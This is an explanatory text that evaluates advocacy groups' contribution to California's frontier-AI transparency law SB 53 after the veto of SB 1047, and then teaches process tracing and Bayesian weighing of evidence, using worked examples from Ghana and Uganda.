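On 29 September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Exactly a year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Economic Security California Action, one of the groups behind SB 53, claimed credit the day it was signed. Its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy" by Wiener, the group and two partners.

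The claim covers both bills, so it has to explain how a defeat in 2024 helped to produce a law in 2025. For a contribution analysis, the story breaks down into these links:

1. Advocacy groups and Wiener bring SB 1047.
2. The debate and the veto lead the governor to appoint a group of experts.
3. The experts recommend an approach based on transparency.
4. Wiener reshapes SB 53 along those lines, as a narrower bill.
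5. Part of the industry drops its opposition.
6. The governor signs.

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that propose or promote it. The advocates' claim is therefore about what the sponsors added to the work of an author who may have wanted such a law anyway.

### Two bills with similar votes and different duties

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* then lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The Assembly approved the last version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9 the next day. Both of these final counts come from an encyclopedia entry under the bill's full title, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier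 Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May. The Assembly later amended it to require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), so the May vote is poor evidence of support for the final law. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 12 September. Senate staff, writing before the roll call was available, gave the count as 45 to 7, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* shows 59 votes in favour. The Senate accepted the amendments 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

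The Senate's last votes on the two bills were almost the same, 30 to 9 and 29 to 8. The legislature was willing to pass rules for frontier developers in both years, but the governor changed his decision, so an evaluator should spend the most effort on explaining that change.

The duties in the bill changed much more than the votes on it. As introduced, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have created a state division to oversee developers, funded partly by fees. Legislators later replaced the division with a nine-member board, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The later bill required audits and set a reporting deadline, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

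| Duty | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |
| Check on compliance | Developers certify compliance every year | Outside audits every year | Developers publish a safety framework and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | Ability to shut the model down, unless the developer has determined that it is safe | Ability to shut the model down, and no release if the catastrophic risk is unreasonable | No ban on release, but published summaries of risk assessments |
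| Serious incidents | Report to the division | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | State hires consultants to create it | Consortium plans it | Consortium plans it |

### Did SB 1047 lead to the working group?

The sponsors' formal role is easy to establish because legislative staff name them in their bill analyses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. The last two also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project. Being named as a sponsor doesn't show who had the idea or wrote the first draft.

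There is better evidence that the groups persisted. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), written on the day of the veto, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action committed themselves to further work on AI safety legislation. Nobody knew then that there would be an SB 53, so hindsight can't have influenced what they wrote.

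The evidence for the second link is mainly timing. Newsom announced the expert group on the day he vetoed the bill, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that he announced it in his veto message, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) promised only to work with the legislature, "technology experts, ethicists, and academia", among others. The experts date his request to September 2024, and the legislature had sent him the bill early that month. Wiener's office describes the group as part of the veto.

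Newsom also wrote in the veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the threats from AI. This is an unusual concession for a veto, and it supports the advocates' claim that they had brought the subject to his attention.

The simplest reading is that SB 1047 prompted this report at this time, because Newsom requested it within weeks of the bill's passage and announced it on the day he had to explain his veto. He might eventually have asked academics for a report on frontier AI without the bill. The main evidence for this is that he already liked to commission expert studies. In September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, he had issued an executive order under which state agencies were analysing AI threats to critical infrastructure.

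### From the report to the bill

The working group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft of its report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended public disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, outside assessment of risks, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

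SB 53 already existed by then, so the report can't have inspired the whole bill, but it could have shaped the duties the Assembly added. In a letter that Senate staff reproduced, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched each of those duties to passages in the report.

Some of the matches between the experts' recommendations and SB 53 prove little. The idea that developers should disclose their safety practices, for example, was common by 2025. Bommasani and colleagues point out that SB 1047 and the promises companies made at the Seoul summit partly aimed at the same thing, and they mention similar bills in New York and Illinois. The match on incident reporting is better evidence. The experts recommended compulsory reports from developers, voluntary reports from the public, and a narrow initial definition of a reportable incident, and SB 53 has all three. The experts cite earlier research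 for combining compulsory and voluntary reports, so that research deserves some of the credit.

SB 53 also departs from the report in ways that show who else had influence. The experts called outside risk assessment "essential". In the summer of 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual audits from 2030 to carry out that recommendation, according to its document *SB 53*, but the audits had been removed by September. The experts also warned against ordinary company-level thresholds because a small firm can build a powerful model, yet SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The experts wanted a way to keep thresholds up to date as well. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer, but the final law only lets a state department make recommendations to the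 legislature.

When the governor signed the law, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were careful to say that it "moves us towards" the principle of "trust but verify". The law does not require audits, so it does more to support trust than verification.

### Who influenced the experts

If the report shaped the law, anyone who shaped the report can also claim some influence on the law. The working group received more than 60 submissions on its draft. Academics, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, or at least 15 each. The group summarised the comments without naming who made them, because it had promised privacy on its submission form.

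A comment to the group may nonetheless have reached the text of SB 53 within weeks. Several respondents told the group about the growth of safety frameworks and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. The group then added references to safety cases to its final report. The Secure AI Project's letter quotes the new passage and cites it as the basis for a particular clause of the bill. But the group also revised its draft after its own further review, and the published summary doesn't show whether a safety group, a professor or a company raised the point.

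Some respondents published their submissions. An evaluator could collect those, ask the others for copies, and look for requests that appear in the final report but not in the March draft. The same search should cover submissions from both industry and advocates, since both could comment.

Supporters of SB 1047 had another way to reach the experts. Yoshua Bengio, who had backed the bill, reviewed the draft, as did researchers with quite different views of AI risk. Reviewing it gave Bengio access to the experts, but doesn't show that he influenced them.

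### How much opposition fell away

The clearest official evidence of influence concerns the bill's opponents. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill since the committee approved it 10 to 0, and explains that they did so to "address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also stopped cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models.

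Committee staff wrote this during the events and had no obvious interest in exaggerating the power of trade associations, so it is stronger evidence than a lobbyist's own account. It doesn't establish which opponent won which change. A company that claimed credit for removing the audits would still need a dated letter or a witness to support that claim.

The sponsors' letter describes an earlier, stricter version of the bill, under which developers would report incidents to the attorney general, who could also redefine which companies the law covers. Senate staff printed the letter's argument even though neither provision was in the version the Senate was about to vote on. An evaluator who took the letter as a description of the law would overstate what the sponsors won.

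The narrowing did not satisfy most of the organised opposition. The Senate's list, which staff checked on 9 September, shows 48 names in support of the bill and eight business groups against it. Two days later, the Assembly committee's staff reported that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and that the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. They cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments. But GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the largest companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against SB 53.

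Opposition to SB 53 split more than it shrank. The Assembly's analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter, but the Senate's list from two days earlier does not, so either Anthropic's support came late or the Senate's staff hadn't recorded it yet. OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, appear on neither side of the Senate's list. They may have found the bill tolerable, or they may have preferred to let trade associations speak for them. Economic Security Project, an affiliate of one sponsor, announced that SB 53 had "backing from AI companies". That is true counting small firms such as Elicit, but Anthropic is the only frontier developer listed as a supporter in the Assembly's analysis.

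To test the fifth link, an evaluator needs each company's letters from both years. The letters would support the advocates' account if a company attacked SB 1047 for its audits and shutdown rules but raised only technical points about SB 53. They would count against it if the company made the same objection to both bills, such as that only Congress should regulate frontier AI.

### Why the governor signed the second bill

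Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 only partly explain why he signed SB 53. He complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people "a false sense of security" while smaller and more specialised models became dangerous. But SB 53 is also limited to very large models. It applies to those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. If this objection had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

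His other objections fit better. He had said that SB 1047 imposed stringent standards on even the most basic uses of a large model and was not based on empirical analysis. SB 53 sets hardly any technical standards, and the experts had meanwhile supplied the analysis. Newsom (2025) called their report "a roadmap" in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*. He had an obvious motive to praise a report he commissioned, so the changes in the bill are better evidence than his praise.

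His staff also negotiated over the text. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". Neither man said which refinements the administration asked for. If it asked for the removal of the audits, the companies may have won that change through the governor rather than the committee. If it asked for nothing of substance, Newsom may not have made the amendments a condition of signing.

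### The rival explanations

The most serious alternative to the sponsors' claim is that Wiener was acting on his own priorities. He wrote both bills, and he told a reporter in 2024 that legislators should get ahead of AI's harms instead of waiting for them. If he had the idea and a text before he met the sponsors, they can't claim to have started the process, although they could still have helped pass the bills. If he would have gone ahead without them, they may have contributed without making much difference. His drafts and diary from 2023 would show whether either was the case.

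The governor's political interests are compatible with the advocates' claim. Newsom's office presented SB 53 as a model for the nation and, in the same release, promoted California's 32 leading AI companies. A governor who wants to look tough on AI without driving away its developers has good reason to veto a strict bill and sign a mild one. But he could sign a bill only if the legislature sent him one. His interests would rule out the advocates' claim if his staff had already planned their own frontier AI bill for 2025, and there is no sign of such a plan.

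SB 53's mildness rules out the claim that advocates defeated the industry. Its sponsors told legislators that its duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which also helps explain why a developer could support the law with little added burden. Advocates may still have been the reason a law passed at all. To check whether the law also changed what companies do, an evaluator could start with its requirement that large developers publish any materially changed framework, and the reasons for the change, within 30 days. Companies had no such legal duty under their voluntary frameworks.

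Federal politics may have affected the timing. Newsom justified state action in his signing message by the lack of national AI standards, but he had also mentioned congressional inaction in his veto message, so that alone can't explain why he changed his mind. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that by 2025 the Trump administration and leading Republicans also wanted a pause on state AI laws. That threat could have hurried California legislators or encouraged companies to wait for federal action. Either effect is compatible with the advocates' claim, because the threat doesn't explain why SB 53 was the bill on offer.

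Another rival explanation is new evidence about the technology's risks. According to Bommasani and colleagues, evidence that AI models could help novices with biological and other weapons had grown since the veto, and even since their own March draft. They relied partly on warnings that OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their own models. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and some of it came from companies he was considering regulating. This explanation is also compatible with the advocates' claim, but the new evidence would have strengthened the case for a law even if no one had campaigned.

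### Should a vetoed bill count as a contribution?

There are two reasons to count SB 1047 among the causes of SB 53. It prompted the report that shaped the law, and it may also have made SB 53 look moderate. Assembly staff described SB 53 to legislators as "much narrower than its predecessor", which gave them SB 1047 as the standard of comparison.

A statement by an opponent gives the first part some support. On the day of the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked the governor and said it expected more work on AI standards in 2025. The chamber had no reason to flatter the sponsors, but it may have been responding to the governor's promise to keep working on the subject rather than to anything the sponsors had achieved.

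Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the vetoed bill, wrote in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the governor had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for responsible rules. A year later the group counted the same defeat as part of a winning campaign. It may have been sincere both times, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that every lost bill contributes to whatever law comes next, because no evidence could refute such a claim.

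SB 1047 may even have done harm. A bill limited to transparency might have passed in 2024, a year earlier, though no one has produced evidence that there was a viable alternative then. KQED reports that SB 1047 "spooked" prominent Californian politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. The fight may also have taught companies how to organise against the next bill.

The most useful evidence would be messages among the governor's staff from August and September 2024. If the staff approached Li, Chayes and Cuéllar because they needed something to offer alongside a veto, SB 1047 deserves credit for the report. If they had planned the group earlier for other reasons, the second link in the causal chain fails. To show that SB 1047 reduced resistance to SB 53, an evaluator would need company documents from 2025 that compare the two bills, or that show a company accepted SB 53 because it feared the return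 of something like SB 1047.

The public record supports counting SB 1047 as a contribution to the content of SB 53, through the report. It is less clear whether SB 1047 made a frontier law more likely. Its sponsors were trying to pass it, so the useful consequences of its veto are poor evidence that their strategy was good, though their decision to try again the next year counts in their favour.

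### Grading the claims

In these grades, "unsupported" means that the public record contains no good evidence for a claim, which could still be true.

| Claim | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 prompted the governor to commission the report | Well supported | Proof that his staff had planned it before the bill passed |
| The report shaped SB 53's duties on disclosure and incidents | Well supported | A draft with the same duties from before March 2025 |
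| Opponents got the bill narrowed | Well supported | Evidence that the changes answered someone else's concerns |
| SB 1047's failure made a law by 2025 more likely | Plausible | A transparency bill that had enough support in 2024 |
| The narrower duties won the governor's signature | Plausible | Testimony that he would have signed a bill with audits |
| SB 53 would have failed without its sponsors | Unsupported | Wiener's drafts and messages showing that he depended on them |
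| One group or company persuaded the governor to sign | Unsupported | Dated messages from his staff that name it |

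## Weighing evidence on a single decision with process tracing

The grades for the Californian claims depend on judging some evidence to be stronger than other evidence. A message between the governor's staff could establish why he commissioned the experts' report, while a sponsor's name on a bill analysis proves very little. Process tracing makes these judgements explicit so that others can dispute them. The evaluator predicts what evidence each step of a claim should have left, looks for it, and works out how much the result should change confidence in the claim. Evaluators also look for such evidence when they use the General Elimination Method, but they can only keep or reject each explanation, whereas with process tracing they can judge it somewhat more or less probable.

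### Actors, actions and traces

Each step in a traceable claim has an actor and an action. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in the World Bank working paper *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, add a "because" clause explaining why one person's action would lead the next person to act. Without these clauses, an evaluator could confirm that every event happened without learning whether one produced the next.

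The digital rights group's claim about contractors breaks down like this:

| Step | Because | Trace to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The group's lawyer emails a draft clause to the committee's counsel on 12 March | The bill protects only employees | The email, in both mailboxes |
| The counsel copies the clause into an amendment | She needs workable text before a deadline | A file first saved after 12 March, with the group's wording |
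| A senator files the amendment | Contractors in her district have complained to her | The filing, and her letters from contractors |
| The committee adopts it on 9 April | The chair wants her vote on the whole bill | The vote, and messages about the bargain |

The group appears only in the first two of the four steps. Even if all four happened as described, the group supplied only the wording, and the senator's bargaining got it adopted.

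The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) recommends using as few steps as possible without making leaps such as "training will lead to new policies". It also distinguishes four kinds of evidence, which here would be the counsel's account of what she did, the mere existence of the email, the order of the dates, and a statistical pattern, such as how often her earlier amendments copied outside text.

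Tracing every meeting in a campaign would cost too much, so Beach and Raimondo advise evaluators to choose a few episodes in which somebody had to overcome an obstacle. In their example, the World Bank's evaluation group examined whether the Bank's data and a major diagnostic report had made a middle-income country's policies more coherent. The evaluators drew up a timeline of protests, speeches by the head of state, parliamentary decisions and reports from other bodies before forming the working hypothesis that the Bank's ideas had helped change the country's development model. A domestic think tank had reached similar conclusions, so a general resemblance between the Bank's report and the final reform document would be consistent with influence from either one.

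### The four tests

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, classifies evidence by whether its absence would rule out the claim and whether its presence would be enough to confirm it. Combining these two criteria gives four tests, which the second step of the group's claim can illustrate.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish a claim. Suppose the group's lawyer and the counsel met for coffee in early March. The meeting makes the claim slightly more plausible, but they might have talked about another bill, and the counsel could have copied the clause without meeting the lawyer.

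A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. Here, the lawyer's email must have reached the counsel before she wrote the amendment. If it didn't, the claim is very doubtful. An email that arrived in time is only weak support, because a busy group would probably have sent the committee something anyway.

A smoking gun is evidence that confirms the claim if found, such as a note in which the counsel tells a colleague to use the group's paragraph on contractors. Not finding such a note weakens the claim only slightly, because most people who copy a paragraph never write one.

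A doubly decisive test confirms an explanation if it passes and eliminates it if it fails. If the committee's software records the source of every pasted passage, the file's history will show whether the passage came from the group's attachment. Such evidence is rare, and Collier cautions that social scientists can seldom eliminate an explanation with certainty.

The same piece of evidence can be a different test when the claim or the background knowledge changes. Identical wording is close to a smoking gun if the phrase is unusual, but only a straw in the wind if the group and the counsel could both have taken the phrase from the state's labour code.

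In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, Befani (2021) describes smoking guns as evidence that a claim's supporters "love to see" and hoop tests as evidence they "hate not to see". Supporters are tempted to search hard for smoking guns and forget hoop tests. An evaluator can counter this by writing down at least one hoop test for every step before opening the files.

### Putting numbers on the tests

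Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change confidence. In its simplest form it uses odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. An evaluator who begins with no view either way has a prior probability of 0.50, or odds of 1, so the odds after the evidence equal the likelihood ratio.

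Suppose the probability that the email is in the records is 0.95 if the counsel copied the group's clause, because emails occasionally vanish, and 0.60 if she didn't. Finding it gives a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58, and raises confidence that she copied the clause from 0.50 to 0.61. If the search fails, the evaluator uses the probabilities of not finding the email, and the ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125, lowers confidence from 0.50 to 0.11.

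Suppose the probability of finding the counsel's note is 0.20 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. The note is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true, so finding it raises confidence to 0.91. The probability of not finding it is high either way, at 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.98 if it is false, so its absence lowers confidence only to 0.45. The table adds invented values for the other two tests.

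| Test | Probability if true | Probability if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

A result of 0.91 means the evaluator is 91% confident that the counsel copied the clause. It does not measure the group's share of the credit or show whether contractors would have won protection without the group. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), states that the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect.

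The figure also covers only one step in the causal chain. If an evaluator is 90 per cent sure of each of four steps, and the doubts about them are unrelated, the probability that all four occurred is about 66 per cent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If the evaluator finds both the email and the note, they can multiply the two ratios only if the items are independent given each hypothesis. That is, if the claim is true, finding one item must not change the chance of finding the other, and the same must hold if the claim is false. If both conditions hold, the combined ratio is 15.8, which gives a confidence of 0.94.

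The email and the note probably don't meet this condition. The counsel could hardly tell a colleague to use the group's paragraph unless the group had sent it. If the note could exist only when the email had arrived, finding the email as well adds no evidence, and confidence should stay at 0.91.

Treating copied press reports as independent evidence can cause a much larger error. Suppose the probability that a newspaper reports that the group wrote the clause is 0.60 if the group did write it and 0.20 if it did not. One report then has a ratio of 3 and raises confidence from 0.50 to 0.75. Three newspapers that investigated separately would give a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and raise confidence to 0.96. But if the second and third papers copied the first, they would have printed the story whether or not it was true, so their reports have a ratio of 1 and confidence stays at 0.75.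 If the first reporter relied on the group's own press release, even 0.75 is too high.

Partial copying falls in between. Perhaps the second paper called the committee before running the story, and would have reprinted it with probability 0.90 if it were true and 0.60 if it were false. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the two reports together give a probability of 0.82 that the story is true.

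Interviews have the same problem. Befani calculates that six independent pieces of weak evidence, each with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, raise confidence in the claim from 0.50 to 0.92, and that ten raise it above 0.98. People are bad at judging this by instinct, so it is worth calculating. But interviews with ten members of one coalition are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Befani adds that colleagues may have more reason to agree on a story when the claim is false than when it is true and they can speak freely, so their answers might be independent if the claim is true and coordinated if it is false.

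An evaluator can handle overlapping evidence by treating it as a single item and estimating one pair of probabilities for it. The more exact approach is to estimate how likely each item is given the ones before it. Befani has found this mostly impractical in real evaluations, partly because it is hard to keep the estimates consistent when the order of the items changes.

### Ghana and Uganda

Oxfam backed the Universal Health Care Campaign in Ghana, which wanted free health care for everyone. A 2013 evaluation used an early form of process tracing, and the Centre for Development Impact later classified some of its evidence by the standard tests. The centre describes a chain in which the campaign leads to joint advocacy by civil society groups, then public awareness, public demand, support from politicians who wanted votes or approval, and a change in policy. It expresses its confidence in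 words rather than numbers.

| Claim | Evidence | Test | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign made member groups better able to plan and advocate together | Members could question the authors of a campaign report on national health insurance, and advocacy grew after publication | Straws in the wind | More plausible, but not proved |
| The same claim | There was little coordinated advocacy before the report | Hoop | Reasonable, together with the straws |
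| The insurance authority changed how it counted active members because of the campaign | Ghana's delegation in Geneva credited the report | Smoking gun | High |

The delegation told an international meeting that the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". Delegates often thank campaigners out of politeness, but the insurance authority had at first dismissed this report, so the admission is more surprising than a routine thank-you. The main rival explanation is that the authority was revising its figures anyway.

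The strength of the quotation as evidence depends on how often a delegation would say such a thing if the report had made no difference. Suppose the probability of such a statement is 0.30 if the campaign's claim is true. If the probability is 0.01 under the rival explanation, confidence in the claim rises from 0.50 to 0.97. If diplomatic courtesy raises that probability to 0.10, confidence rises only to 0.75. The centre's verdict of "high confidence" is reasonable, but it applies to a method of counting members. The campaign wanted free care, and no evidence as strong as the Geneva statement connects the campaign to that goal.

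The hoop test does not conclusively rule out the rival explanation that the groups had already been planning to work together. The centre takes the lack of earlier advocacy as disproof, but groups can plan quietly for months before anyone outside notices. Private minutes from before the report would be a better test.

The centre also classified the evidence after it was collected, which it thinks is sometimes unavoidable. But an evaluator who already has a striking quotation will find it hard to judge fairly how surprising that quotation would be if a rival explanation were true.

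The Ghana evaluation was, to Befani's knowledge, the first use of process tracing in development evaluation, and reworking it helped her think of a version that uses probabilities. She and staff at IIED, a research institute, then applied that version to a study of policy influence. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (*Clearing the fog*, 2016) use IIED's research in Uganda to show how to write a contribution claim as a process and link each step to particular evidence. They argue that estimates of net effect can't capture all the causes of a policy change, and that evaluators should test whether a clearly defined process took place. Three of the four authors worked at IIED, so outsiders have particular reason to check the evidence and the scoring.

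Befani's later example, the claim that one organisation's publication shaped an institution's strategy, shows what numerical confidence levels look like. Her figures, starting from 0.50, are these:

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Confidence if found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two documents broadly agree | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Long passages are identical | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
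| The organisation shared confidential drafts | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

Befani calls the shared drafts a straw in the wind, but they raise confidence more than the broad agreement does, even though the broad agreement is a passed hoop test. The test names are therefore a poor guide to how strong the evidence is, and an evaluator who has the probabilities should use them instead.

If the three items are independent, together they bring confidence to almost 0.99. Befani assumes independence only for illustration, since documents with identical passages will naturally agree in general too. If the other two items added nothing to the identical passages, confidence would be 0.91, and the chance that the claim is wrong would be about one in eleven, compared with one in ninety if the items were independent.

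### Are the numbers worth having?

In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), the political scientist Sherry Zaks argues that supporters of these calculations promise too much. Zaks examined claims that the method lets researchers deal fully with rival explanations and protects them from confirmation bias, and concluded that, in its current state, it introduces more bias than it corrects. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) that this conclusion reflected misunderstandings, and took a much more positive view of what Bayesian reasoning can add to qualitative research.

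The most obvious worry is false precision. Nobody has counted how often committee counsels write incriminating notes, so the 0.20 and 0.02 above are guesses, yet a result such as 0.91 looks like a measurement. Fairfield and Charman, who regard Bayesian probability as the ideal for scientific inference, admit in *Formal Bayesian process tracing* that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". The arithmetic can also make thin evidence look conclusive. An evaluator with ten weak clues could report 98 per cent confidence even though no witness or document showed the counsel using the group's text.

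Befani addresses this by using ranges. An evaluator who is "highly confident" that identical passages would not appear without influence can set that probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The result is between 0.77 and 0.91, which she translates back into words as cautious to high confidence. A careful evaluator can report only the lower figure. The ends of a range are still judgements, but a reader can see whether the conclusion holds at the less favourable end.

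Publishing the scores also lets readers see how much a challenge matters. If the trade union produces older bills with the same wording, the evaluator might raise the probability of seeing that wording without influence from 0.05 to 0.25, which lowers confidence from 0.91 to 0.67. Befani suggests being especially suspicious when both probabilities for a favoured claim are low, because finding the evidence then seems to support the claim strongly, while not finding it seems to do the claim little harm. Open scoring works only if somebody checks the scores, and a busy foundation may read only the final figure.

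Priors are a separate problem because two honest people can start with different ones. After finding the counsel's note, someone who started at 0.50 moves to 0.91, a sceptic who started at 0.10 moves to only 0.53, and a supporter of the group who started at 0.80 moves to 0.98. The evaluator can avoid imposing a prior by publishing the likelihood ratio, which is 10 in all three cases, and showing the posterior it produces from several priors.

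Zaks's objection about rivals is more fundamental. The calculation works properly only if the hypotheses exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, but several explanations of a law are often true at once. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits Zaks with identifying three other ways rival explanations can be related.

Evaluators can fix this by turning overlapping causes into separate hypotheses about what happened. Suppose the amendment contains one phrase found only in the digital rights group's draft and another found only in the trade union's. The probability of each phrase appearing in the amendment is 0.50 if the counsel used only the draft that contains it, 0.02 if she used only the other draft, and 0.40 if she combined the two.

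| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of finding both phrases | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She used only the group's draft | 1/3 | 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.06 |
| She used only the union's draft | 1/3 | 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 | 0.06 |
| She combined them | 1/3 | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 | 0.89 |

An evaluator who considered only the first two hypotheses would have ended with 0.50 for each and might have declared the evidence inconclusive. With the third included, the evidence strongly suggests that both organisations contributed. Bennett and colleagues are right that the method still works when causes overlap. But the evaluator has to think of the third hypothesis, and can't use a formula to discover that a fourth is missing. For instance, the counsel may have copied an older amendment that already combined the two phrases.

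López and Bowers (2023), in *A p-value for process tracing and other N = 1 studies*, respond to Zaks's complaints by changing the calculation. They build on an experiment in which the statistician Ronald Fisher gave a colleague eight cups of tea, four with the milk poured first, and asked her to pick out those four. Someone guessing would choose all four correctly once in 70 attempts. For a political decision, López and Bowers imagine an urn containing all the possible evidence, and assume that more of it favours the rival explanation. They then calculate how often a researcher drawing from that urn would get evidence at least as favourable to the claim as the evidence actually collected. They also work out how biased the evidence would have to be to overturn the result.

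Their approach needs no prior, and they designed it to make false positives less likely than false negatives. An evaluator must still decide what counts as one observation, and could make the result look stronger by splitting one interview into five observations.

Zaks's criticism is a convincing argument against reporting 0.94 as if somebody had measured it. It is a weaker argument for abandoning the reasoning behind the number, because an evaluator who avoids numbers must still judge whether a document would be surprising under a rival explanation. The numbers are probably most useful during the work, when an evaluator can use them to check whether the conclusion depends on one assumption about unusual wording, or whether another friendly interview would change it much.

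### Missing evidence when negotiations are secret

In "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story that Collier uses for teaching, a dog stays silent while somebody takes a racehorse from its stable at night. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor. The silence is evidence only because the dog was there and would have barked at a stranger.

For the same reason, an evaluator who can't find the lawyer's email has to ask whether the search could have found it. With full access to the records, a failed search lowers confidence from 0.50 to 0.11. If the committee keeps its files closed, the evaluator might have only a one in ten chance of seeing the email even if it exists. The probability of finding it is then 0.095 if the claim is true and 0.06 if it is false. A failed search therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.905 ÷ 0.94, which lowers confidence only from 0.50 to 0.49.

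Contrary evidence is something the evaluator finds that would be unlikely if the claim were true. For example, an amendment that already contained the clause on 10 March would count against the claim, even with the rest of the file kept secret.

Befani draws a similar distinction, calling a smoking gun that fails to appear "absence of evidence" and a failed hoop test "evidence of absence." For evaluators who don't want to use probabilities, she proposes five levels of support, from strong support for a claim to strong support for its opposite. Under her scheme, the result is "possible support for the opposite" if the evaluator looked for a smoking gun, didn't find one, and never identified a hoop test. When officials negotiate in private, that label could mislead readers and "untested" would be more accurate, because a missing smoking gun is weak evidence even when the evaluator has access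 to the files, and weaker without it.

EU lawmakers also settled parts of the AI Act in closed talks, and in such cases the best evidence is often held outside the negotiations. The digital rights group has its own copy of anything it sent and a strong reason to show it. If the group kept its emails but can't produce the one in question, the failed hoop test counts almost as much as it would if the committee's records were open. A company that prefers to lobby discreetly has no such reason to share its files, so its silence is much weaker evidence.

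Leaks are selective in the same way. People involved in a negotiation usually leak documents that make them look influential or their opponents look bad. The evaluator should therefore estimate both the chance that a document existed and the chance that someone would have released it.

Asking for confidential papers can also endanger the people who hold them. Befani writes that a colleague's attempt to apply the method revealed this risk. An official may be able to help by confirming a date by telephone instead of handing over a file. For each missing trace, the evaluation should record where the evaluator looked, who controlled the records, and whether anyone was likely to have kept a copy.

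## Civil society, industry and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

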